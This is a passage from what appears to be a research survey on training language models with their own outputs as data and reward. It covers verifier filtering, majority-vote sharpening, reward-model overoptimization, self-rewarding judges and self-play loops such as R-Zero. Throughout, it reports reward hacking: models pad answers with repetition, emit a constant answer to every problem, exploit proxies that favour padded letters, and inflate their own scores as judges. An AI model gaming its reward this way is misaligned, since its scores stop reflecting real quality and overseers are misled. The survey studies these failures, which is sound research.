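The correction depends on the scatter in the model's answers. If the model answers with almost no randomness, the verifier mostly accepts answers to questions that the model already gets right, so retraining teaches the model little. A very strict verifier (very small δ) also leaves few examples to learn from. When Sheen and Zhou updated only some of the model's parameters, as developers often do to save computation, tightening the verifier first lowered the error and then raised it.

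A biased verifier limits how far the model can improve. If the acceptance window in the example is centred 0.2 above the truth, the model's error converges to 0.2. That helps a model that started with an error of 0.3 and harms one that started at 0.1. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study this case more generally in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. They find that an outside verifier can prevent collapse, but according to Sumit and colleagues' summary, the early gains level off or reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable.

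### Filtering by the model's own confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, show that errors grow exponentially under recursive training without enough real data. They then derive error bounds for a loop in which the model filters its outputs by internal confidence, and show that this filtering alone can prevent collapse, even with no outside verifier and only synthetic training data.

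Any guarantee of this kind needs an assumption about the first model, because a confidence filter keeps the same confident answers whether they are true or false. Either confident outputs must tend to be good, or the loop must stay close to a first model that was already good. Preventing collapse is a weaker result than improvement, since it only requires that errors do not build up.

Confidence filters can also do harm that an error bound does not measure. If confidence means high probability, a filter that keeps the most confident half of the birdwatchers' notes will probably discard the hoopoe in the first round. When Sumit and colleagues kept only the more confident half of their model's answers, the model became more overconfident than it did without the filter. They ran this test only once, and the result is compatible with Fu and colleagues' bound, which limits error rather than overconfidence.

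Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on an eighth of a collection of news summaries, had it summarise all the articles, and kept the summaries that were most predictable to it. A model trained on these did better than the first one, so self-selection seemed to improve on the original model. But the loop was not closed, because it included articles that the first model had not trained on. In the same experiment, selection by Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, worked about as well as random selection, so a stronger model is not always a better verifier of a weaker one's output.

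### Majority votes and the sharpening theorem

A self-consistency reward based on majority votes uses no outside information. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that, under certain assumptions, such a reward makes the model converge on the answer it was already most likely to give. They call this *sharpening*.

Each solution earns 1 if it ends in the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Ideal training with a drift penalty therefore multiplies the probability of every solution with the majority answer by e^(1/β) and that of the others by 1, then rescales. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, its new probability is

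$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each step multiplies the odds by the same number. With p = 0.4 and β = 1, the odds start at 0.67 and grow by a factor of about 2.72 each time:

| Step | Odds of the majority answer | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 4.93 | 0.83 |
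| 3 | 13.4 | 0.93 |

This calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the numbers are the same even if the majority answer is wrong. In the limit, the model always gives the majority answer, but it can still reach that answer by different routes, in the same relative proportions as before training.

The probabilities in the table are upper bounds on what real training would reach, because each is the optimum for a fixed reward and an actual update moves only part of the way to that optimum. If every update covered a tenth of the distance, the first would raise the probability from 0.40 to about 0.42. Near the end, each update would shrink the remaining probability of other answers by about 6% instead of 63%.

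The derivation also measures drift from the current model at each step. If the developer instead keeps the reference model frozen, the optimum for β = 1 stays at 0.64 however long training continues. This protection is weak at the low penalties developers often use. With β = 0.1, the frozen-reference optimum is above 0.9999.

He et al. assume that every update makes the majority answer more likely and that the same answer wins every vote. The second assumption can fail when the model samples few solutions. If the two leading answers have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35 and the model writes eight solutions, the runner-up gets more votes than the leader about 36% of the time. Chance in the early votes can therefore determine which answer the model settles on.

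Sharpening can still raise accuracy. Suppose the model's most likely answer to each of 100 questions has a probability of 0.4. This answer is right for 60 of the questions. For the other 40, the right answer has a probability of 0.3. A single attempt is correct 36% of the time before sharpening and 60% of the time after complete sharpening. A majority vote over many samples from the original model would also score 60%, so training adds no knowledge, but it saves computation by producing the result of the vote in a single attempt.

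Sharpening also removes the right answers to the 40 questions with a wrong favourite. Eight samples from the first model would have included the right answer to such a question 94% of the time, so a reliable verifier could have found it. After sharpening, the model no longer produces it. The theorem treats each question separately, but training on one question can change the answers to others. In He and colleagues' experiments, voting improved accuracy at first, before accuracy fell.

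### Over-optimising a proxy reward

A reward model trained on human comparisons does contain outside information, but only a limited amount. Optimising against it often improves the true quality at first and then harms it. An invented example shows why. A model writes three kinds of letter, and the reward model overrates the padded ones:

| Kind of letter | Initial share | Proxy reward | True quality |
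| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Clear and helpful | 29% | 1 | 1 |
| Padded with false reassurance | 1% | 2 | −1 |

Ideal training again multiplies each share by exp(r/β) and rescales, where r is the proxy reward. Lower values of β allow more optimisation:

| Drift penalty β | Divergence from the first model | Average proxy reward | Average true quality | Padded letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
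| No training | 0 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 5% |
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 16% |
| 1/3 | 1.59 | 1.32 | 0.17 | 38% |
| 1/4 | 2.68 | 1.63 | −0.30 | 64% |

Light optimisation mostly replaces plain letters with helpful ones, so the proxy and the true quality rise together. Stronger optimisation then replaces the helpful letters with padded ones. The reward model had the same error from the start, but it hardly mattered while padded letters were rare. A random sample of 100 letters from the first model would contain one padded letter on average, so an accuracy test on such a sample could easily miss the error.

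Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring it with people would have required a very large number of judgments, so they let a "gold" reward model play the part of the human raters. They trained proxy reward models on its verdicts and optimised language models against the proxies. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a curve of the form

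$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain is largest at a divergence of about 7.4 and has disappeared by about 55. The gold model is not human judgment, so the experiment shows how a proxy departs from another model, not from people.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to results from direct alignment methods, which train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem of overoptimization.

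Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a divergence of at most D, the average gain in true reward is at most

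$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\;\log(1+2qM)\}},$$

where q is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit reflects how far the model can move. Picking the best of n random answers gives a gain of roughly σ√(2 log n) and a divergence of roughly log n, so a gain of that size needs that much drift. The second limit reflects what the comparisons can reveal. At most 2M answers appear in them, and in this model the developer knows nothing about the rest.

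With 300,000 comparisons and q = 0.001, the second limit caps the gain at about 3.6σ. Ten times as much data raises the cap by 17%. Allowing more divergence than log(1 + 2qM) cannot raise the cap, and leaves more room to exploit the proxy's errors. The assumption of independence rules out generalising to answers that nobody compared, which real reward models can do. Even so, a formula based on the square root of a logarithm fitted Aouad and colleagues' experiments well. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

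### Generating and verifying

On some tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Integrating a function can be hard, but a program can test a proposed answer numerically at a few points. He et al. see this *generation–verification gap* as a more promising source of reward than a model's confidence, because a proof checker or compiler does not become less reliable as the model attempts harder problems.

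Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue model was much better at generating a correct answer than at identifying it. They used beam search to produce 50 candidate answers per matrix. At least one candidate was correct to within 1% for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate the model considered most likely was correct for only 19.2%. The first figure somewhat overstates the model's ability to generate correct answers, since 50 slightly different guesses have a good chance of including a close one. Still, a matrix's eigenvalues must add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so simple arithmetic could have ruled out many of the wrong candidates without an answer key.

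A language model that judges its own answers can improve by filtering them for retraining only if it accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. With φ and ψ as before, filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by φ/ψ. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are correct, 40% contain errors it can recognise and 40% contain errors it cannot. If it rejects only the recognisable errors, a third of the remaining answers are correct. After the model retrains on these, the same filter rejects nothing, so further progress would require a better verifier.

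Training could in principle improve the verifier as well. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that models that reason better also tend to be better judges, particularly in mathematics and coding. But this suggests that a model may also judge poorly on the kinds of problems it solves poorly. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether a verifier that trains itself escapes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere.

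### Learnable information

A model that generates its own training data with no outside input gains no information about the world in Shannon's sense, because everything in the data comes from its weights and random noise, and processing a source cannot increase the information it carries about the world. This is the basis of a general argument that a closed loop cannot improve at all. However, Shannon information measures uncertainty and does not account for how hard something is to compute. A solver with limited time may still learn a great deal from consequences of what it already knows that it could not work out before.

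For example, a proposer can multiply 61 by 53 and give the solver 3,233 to factor into primes. The proposer already has the answer, while the solver has to search for it. Such problems add no facts beyond the rules of arithmetic, but practice on them may still make the solver better at factoring.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, use a measure that takes this into account. For a data stream X, they consider all predictors P that fit within a given number of parameters and amount of computation, and choose the one that minimises

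$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The first term is the length of the predictor's description, and the second is the information still needed to specify the data once the predictor is known, which is the part that still looks random. The length of the best predictor is the measure of *learnable information*. A stream that repeats "01" has almost no learnable information because a tiny program predicts it perfectly, and coin flips have almost none because no program predicts them. Useful training data lies between these extremes, at a point that depends on the learner. Factoring four-digit numbers may suit a small model, but products of enormous primes would look random to it.

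Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that self-play can continue only while it produces new learnable information, and that this requires three conditions. The proposer and verifier must improve along with the solver, or the tasks become trivial. The model must gain parameters or thinking time so that it can learn more structure. The loop must also bring in outside material, such as documents, because a fixed source eventually runs out of useful exercises. The researchers also measured information gain in self-play on coding problems.

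The three conditions are plausible design principles, but the mathematics does not prove them. For example, a larger computing budget can only lower the minimum of the *sum* of the two terms. The learnable part need not grow, since a more powerful learner might find a shorter explanation of the same data.

Learnable information can also be false. A proposer that consistently applied the wrong rule for leap years would produce orderly data that a solver could learn well. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes a related failure in an experiment on recovering the hidden rules behind data. A system that trained only on its own evidence stayed internally coherent, but its accuracy on outside tests remained at about 54%. With independent checks on randomly chosen cases, accuracy rose to 99%. A closed loop can derive more consequences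 from its existing rules, but it needs outside evidence to detect that a rule is wrong.

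## Experiments in which a model rewards its own answers

In the simplest closed loops, people write the questions and the model rewards its own answers. Researchers have mostly tested these loops on mathematics, because they can withhold the answer key during training and use it afterwards to check whether correct answers still earn higher rewards.

### Confidence and agreement

A confidence reward comes from the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. One version is the average log-probability of an answer y,

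$$r_{\text{conf}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where x is the question, |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and y_{<t} stands for the tokens before position t. The reward is never above zero, and it is closer to zero the surer the model was of each token.

An agreement reward compares several samples. If the model writes N solutions with final answers a_1 to a_N, the majority-vote reward is

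$$r_{\text{vote}}(x,y_i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the most common answer,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Voting needs final answers that a program can extract and match, such as numbers, while a confidence reward works on any text. Both rely on the model being right more often when it is sure. This can be true of the starting model but not later in training, because optimising confidence can increasingly weaken its link to correctness, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes.

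### Early gains from voting

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a benchmark's questions without the answers, then tested them on the same questions. They called this test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote 64 solutions, its most common answer served as the pseudo-label, and 32 of the solutions were used to update the model. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct before and after training. AIME and AMC are American school mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of competition-style problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

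| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

He and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 68.1% of single attempts right after training, while a majority vote over 1,024 samples from the original model got 50.8%. (They give the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the trained scores for this model and the other one in the comparison equal those that Zuo and colleagues list for AMC.) If training only reinforced the model's most common answer to each question separately, the trained model could at best match the original's majority vote. Training on one question evidently improved answers to others, and the majority votes also became more accurate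 as training went on.

Some of the gain may have little to do with reasoning. He and colleagues cite another group's analysis that traces early improvement to learning the expected output format. A base model loses marks on problems it can solve if it puts the answer where the grading program doesn't check for it, so learning the format can raise its score even if it learns no mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also cites a concern that underreported baselines inflate the benefits of such training.

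### Accuracy rises, then falls

He and colleagues studied longer runs by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote eight solutions per problem. One run rewarded solutions that matched the majority answer, and another rewarded those that matched the true answer. The first run initially matched or beat the second on three competition benchmarks, but its accuracy later fell while its reward kept rising.

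He et al. call this model collapse, but it is reward hacking within a single training run. Entropy also fell faster than it did with true answers.

A wrong vote does less damage early in training than later. Suppose the model writes eight wrong solutions to 17 × 24. Two end in 398, and the other six each end in a different number. The vote picks 398 and wrongly rewards two solutions, but it correctly gives the other six nothing. Once training has made the model more consistent, all eight may end in 398, making all eight rewards wrong. The damage is worse if a few solutions are right, because the vote then penalises them. *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (2026) shows this with a problem where the correct answer, 13, received no reward while the majority's answer, 4, received the full reward.

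He and colleagues then varied four settings for each of five rewards: the sampling temperature, the number of solutions per problem, the batch size for each update, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the majority-vote reward, the smallest batches made training fail within 20 steps, because the model had already changed by the time it learned from many of its samples. The drift penalty delayed failure by only about 40 steps. With the most stable combination of settings, training still failed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data.

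Training failed sooner when more votes were taken. It failed within 180 steps with 32 solutions per problem and within 220 with 16, but survived a full pass over the data with eight or fewer. More samples give a better estimate of the model's most common answer, which may not be the right one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish chance variation in a small sample of votes from a bias that would remain with unlimited votes. Because this bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision, their training method addresses chance variation, by making more cautious updates on questions where the vote is unreliable. It matched or beat the strongest rival in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

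He et al. conclude that training eventually fails whatever the settings. That conclusion depends heavily on the 1,000-step result, because most of the tuning runs lasted a single pass. Self-certainty, one of the confidence rewards, was a partial exception because it stayed stable however many solutions the model wrote, though it improved the model very little.

### How each reward fails

The five rewards were the majority vote and four measures of confidence. The first measure averages the log-probability in the formula above over the tokens of an answer. The second averages the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, and the third multiplies the token probabilities together. The fourth, self-certainty, measures how far the next-token distribution is from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

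The failures took three forms, and two of them follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose the model can respond to a problem in one of three ways:

| Response | Product of probabilities | Average log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bare guess: 5 tokens, each with probability 0.8 | 0.33 | −0.22 |
| A worked solution: 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9 | 0.00003 | −0.11 |
| The same solution plus 300 tokens of repetition, each with probability 0.999 | 0.00002 | −0.03 |

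The product is much higher for the bare guess, even though the model was less sure of each token in it, because every extra token in a longer answer multiplies the product by a number below 1. In the experiment, the model trained on this reward became confident and gave very short answers. He and colleagues think correcting for length would probably reduce the problem.

Averaging corrects for length but favours padded responses, because repetitive text is easy to predict and each repeated token pulls the average towards zero. Models trained on either averaged reward filled their answers with repetition, and their entropy fell without a matching gain in correctness.

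Performance declined slowly when the reward was based on majority voting or self-certainty. Majority voting depends only on the final answer, so shortening or padding the working doesn't directly increase the reward. Self-certainty compares each next-token distribution with a uniform one, which He and colleagues consider a gentler pressure than maximising probability directly.

The decline under voting starts slowly but can become sharp. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used votes over 32 solutions to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems. On all three, the model's peak score was about twice its score before training, and on two it matched the peak of a model trained on true answers. On DAPO, the hardest set, accuracy peaked at 400 to 600 steps, before the model had seen every problem once, then dropped sharply just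 as the vote reward jumped.

After the drop, the model wrote essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. A constant answer earns the full vote reward. Entropy alone would have been an unreliable warning sign, since the tokens before the answer had become more random.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the drop:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could locate with true answers to just 1% of the problems.
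- They took the votes once, from the original model, and kept those labels fixed. A constant answer then earns little, because the labels differ between problems. Accuracy reached about the same level as with changing labels.
- They trained on only the easiest third of the problems, which prevented reward hacking for three passes over the data. The original model's own votes were enough to identify the easy ones.

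Only the first of these needs correct answers. Fixed labels remove the reward for drifting towards one answer, but they preserve every mistake in the original votes.

### Single problems and small datasets

He and colleagues also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 random problems, one at a time, repeating each problem 100 times and using average log-probability as the reward. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred. The outcome depended on whether the most confident of its eight samples was usually right, which was sometimes the case even when its most likely answer was wrong.

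Training on one problem could still help with another. The researchers picked six problems on which the most confident sample was mostly wrong and trained on each separately. The model went from wrong to right on two problems outside the training set. However, these were the same two problems that had improved this way when the model trained on them directly, so they were unusually favourable tests. The result shows that such transfer is possible but is little evidence of how common it is.

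He and colleagues varied the number of distinct training problems while keeping every run at 600 steps of 32 problems each. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those on 512 or more ended in reward hacking. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same with all three random seeds. Even when the 32 problems were chosen so that almost every initial vote was wrong, training improved scores on other problems, so the gain cannot have come from accurate labels.

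Repeating 32 problems 600 times does less harm than seeing thousands of problems once or twice, because the model's solutions to each problem in a small set come to agree and soon stop providing a training signal. Shafayat and colleagues saw this with the 30 problems of AIME 2024. On nearly every problem, the model came to give the same answer at each attempt, and its accuracy stayed high. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still differ, and the model can remove this disagreement by giving the same answer to every problem.

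Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turns this idea into a calculation. Suppose there are N problems, each with two possible answers, and the log-odds of the first answer to problem i are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The parameter u_i affects only problem i, while v affects all of them. It might represent a general liking for one number, for example, and λ is its strength. Under majority voting, the average change is

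$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}\,F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\langle F\rangle,$$

where η is the learning rate, F is the average push from the votes on one problem, and ⟨F⟩ is its average over all problems. With three samples per problem, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of the first answer.

The first term sharpens each problem's own favourite. It gets weaker as N grows, because each problem receives a smaller share of the training. The second term pushes all problems towards the same answer, and it does not weaken. If half the problems lean each way, the pushes cancel, but a small imbalance grows for as long as the model is undecided, which here means that p is between about 0.21 and 0.79. With few problems, each one settles on its own favourite before the imbalance matters. With many, the shared push wins. The changeover comes at roughly

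$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln(F^*/F_0)},$$

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, F_0 the initial push and F* ≈ 0.096 the largest possible push.

With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, for example, training fails above about 660 problems if the model initially gives its most likely answers a probability of 60%. The limit is about 3,400 problems at 70%, and there is no limit above 79%. A model that starts with a higher probability on these answers can therefore train on more problems without failing, whether or not the answers are right.

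Ding tested the mechanism in a small transformer. Removing the shared direction prevented the failure, and restoring it brought the failure back. Measurements taken before training ranked the runs by risk, but yes-or-no forecasts based on them were no better than always predicting failure, partly because the network changed during training in ways the calculation does not include. The limit of somewhere between 128 and 512 problems therefore probably applies only to models and settings like those He and colleagues used.

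### Models that judge their own answers

A model can also assess its own answers. He et al. tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, so checking a solution takes only arithmetic. The model's judgments became less accurate at around step 200, as it began to exploit its own checking, but their accuracy then recovered while the share of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-tuned version improved from above 60% to above 80% and worked with both checking prompts the researchers tried, while the base model worked with only one.

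Answers to open-ended requests are hard to check. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of judging answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new request, scored them out of five, and trained on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The researchers repeated this once, using the second model's scores to train the third.

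| Measure | First model | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of answers, relative to the first model | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The most promising result was that the model's judging improved slightly along with its writing. But Liu and colleagues, in their survey of reward models, warn that a judge's accuracy on a test may not reflect its usefulness in training. The model's answers also grew longer, which makes the win rates harder to trust because judge models tend to score longer answers higher. In a small blind comparison, the researchers also preferred the later models, which makes it less likely that the whole gain came from GPT-4's bias as a judge.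 They left open whether reward hacking had occurred. Gains in mathematics and logical reasoning were small, which the researchers took as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a method meant to control answer length and improve the model's judging. When answers had similar scores, the researchers paired the shortest good answer with the longest bad one for training. They also gave the model a third role, comparing pairs of its own judgments, and trained it on the results. Over four rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on a length-adjusted version of the benchmark rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, while the average length of its answers hardly changed. With the length rule but no judge training, it reached 35.5%.

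But training the judge created new biases. When two judgments gave different scores, the model preferred the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round. The judge learned from these preferences to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to tell good answers from better ones. The model also increasingly preferred whichever judgment came first. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and the early improvement in its agreement with human rankings did not last.

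A more recent loop did better with more specific criteria. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), Qwen3-32B graded its own answers to health questions against rubrics (lists of points to check). Two versions reached final scores of 0.486 and 0.500, compared with 0.446 for the reinforcement learning baseline. Answers grew to the maximum length within 700 to 800 steps, but the score on a hard health benchmark kept rising afterwards, so length cannot explain all of the improvement. The rubrics also give the loop outside information that a general five-point scale lacks.

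### Other models and subjects

The turning point depends strongly on the model. When He and colleagues trained models on majority votes, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B failed by step 40, while Qwen2.5-1.5B lasted until about step 200. A version of the Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning examples stayed stable throughout. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. He and colleagues therefore propose using a short run on votes to choose a base model. They say this needs no answer key, but they define failure as the point at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones, which can't be measured without the key.

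It is unclear whether larger models are safer. In both model families that He and colleagues tested, the smaller model lasted longer (1.7 billion parameters against 4 billion, and 3 billion against 8 billion). Zuo and colleagues found that larger models gained more, but they trained the models only briefly and on small test sets, where failure is less likely. In their experiments, voting also raised the AIME 2024 score of a Llama model already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning from 51.7% to 69.2%, so the early gains are not limited to weak models. None of the voting experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and models of that size are too small to predict when a leading model would stop improving and start getting worse.

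Self-supplied rewards also work better in mathematics, particularly for Qwen models, whose pretraining data included a great deal of it. Rahman and colleagues tested these rewards on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Qwen models improved at mathematics and science but not at the puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. Llama models did not generalise well on any of the three. They reached high training rewards sooner than the Qwen models and kept more varied outputs, so a lack of variety does not explain their poor generalisation. Their reasoning steps often failed to support their answers. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model did improve with self-supplied rewards after Rahman and colleagues pretrained it further on mathematics and fine-tuned it on explicit reasoning.

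## Experiments in which a model writes its own problems

Programs learned games by playing against themselves long before language models existed, including Arthur Samuel's checkers program in the 1950s and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program in the 1990s. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. That year, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues also had one agent set goals in a simulated environment while another tried to reach them. In all these systems, something outside both players determines who has succeeded.

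Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that the rules of a game also make difficulty hard to fake. To trouble a strong opponent, a chess player has to find a really demanding position. A model that writes word problems can trouble a solver with vague wording, or with a template that happens to produce conflicting answers, because no rule of language forbids such questions.

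The systems that *LongZero* (2026) describes as removing the human-written questions themselves appeared in 2025. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, kept an outside referee, the Python interpreter, by restricting the tasks to code. Besides predicting a program's output, the solver may have to find an input that gives a stated output or work out the program from examples. One model plays both roles. If a share s of the solver's attempts at a task succeed, the proposer earns

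$$r = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1,\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues wanted tasks of moderate difficulty, but this formula gives the highest reward to tasks that are barely solvable. With eight attempts, a task solved once gets a reward of 0.875 and a task solved four times gets 0.5. The reward is zero if all eight attempts fail, which is more likely for harder tasks, so the average reward is highest when the solver's true success rate is about 26%.

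After training on these coding tasks alone, two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters gained 10.9 and 15.2 points on mathematics benchmarks. Larger models gained more overall. The coding version of Qwen improved by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and by 13.2 at 14 billion.

### How R-Zero rewards a question

R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues released in August 2025, does not use an interpreter. The proposer and solver start as copies of the same base model, and the proposer writes mathematics problems in plain English. According to *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), the two take turns training. The proposer trains while the solver stays frozen, and then the solver trains on the new questions, using its own majority-vote answers as pseudo-labels.

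The solver answers each question several times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer earns

$$r = 1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|.$$

A question gets a reward of 0 if all the solver's answers agree, 0.2 if 90% agree, 0.6 if 70% agree, and the maximum of 1 if 50% agree. The idea is that a question with 50% agreement is at the edge of the solver's ability.

But agreement can be low for other reasons. Take the question "Ana has 12 apples. She gives away a third of them and then half. How many are left?" The answer is 4 if "half" means half of the remaining eight, and 2 if it means half of the original twelve. If five of ten samples give 4 and the other five give 2, the question gets the full reward. A sound but difficult counting problem also gets the full reward if five samples reach the right answer and the rest make five different mistakes, or if five samples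 make the same mistake and only a minority reach the right answer. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) notes that the reward captures only how confused the solver is.

R-Zero's data gate doesn't separate these cases, because it uses the same measure of agreement. In Dineen and colleagues' runs, it accepted questions with agreement between 0.3 and 0.7, so all three questions would have entered the training pool. On the apples question, the solver would then learn to prefer whichever reading happened to get more votes.

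R-Zero also penalises repetition. A program groups the questions in a batch by the word sequences they share, and each question loses reward in proportion to the size of its group.

### Fifteen rounds of self-play

The first experiments with R-Zero stopped after three rounds. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran several self-training loops for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters. In the run they examined most closely, accuracy on unseen problems from the MATH benchmark peaked at 43.0% in round 4, then fell to 38.3% by round 8 and 28.9% by round 15.

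The researchers tracked four of the usual warning signs: the variance of the rewards, the entropy of the model's outputs and two measures of how varied its wording was. All four fluctuated with no clear relation to the decline.

The main text calls this run R-Zero, but the appendices describe a plainer loop, which the researchers built without question selection or reward shaping and which graded answers against the true ones. The appendices list R-Zero separately, with a later peak and a smaller decline. The table gives accuracy on MATH for the plain loop and the three proposer–solver systems. R-Diverse is Li and colleagues' modified version of R-Zero.

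| Loop | Best round | Accuracy in best round | Accuracy in round 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain loop | 4 | 43.0% | 28.9% |
| Absolute Zero | 9 | 48.3% | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | 9 | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| R-Diverse | 8 | 49.9% | 45.5% |

All four declined. However, the researchers used the same verifier for all the published methods, so Python may not have checked Absolute Zero's answers as it did in the original system.

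In the plain loop, the model became less consistent and also stopped finding any correct solution to some problems. When the researchers drew eight solutions per problem, at least one was correct for 75.4% of problems in round 4 but only 55.6% in round 15. The average number of different correct approaches per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

To detect the decline early, Wang and colleagues measured how much of each round's text was new. After every round they fine-tuned a fresh copy of a small language model, Pythia-160M, on that round's questions and answers. They then compared how well it predicted the next round. The *learnable information gain* of round t is

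$$C_t=\bar\ell(\mathcal D_t)-\bar\ell(\mathcal D_{t-1}),$$

where D_t is the text of round t and the bar denotes the average loss per token under the small model trained on round t − 1. If the old text costs 1.2 per token and the new text costs 1.5, the gain is 0.3. If the small model fitted the old round perfectly, the gain would equal

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1})+H(p_t)-H(p_{t-1}),$$

where p_t is the distribution of round t's text and H is entropy per token.

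The divergence and the change in entropy can cancel. Suppose one round consists of two equally common questions and the next repeats only one of them. The divergence is log 2 and the entropy falls by log 2, so the gain is zero, which is correct because the new round only dropped a question. The measure is less reliable when a round adds material. Random digits would count as new because they would be very hard for the small model to predict, whereas Liu, Qi and colleagues' measure of learnable information excludes such noise.

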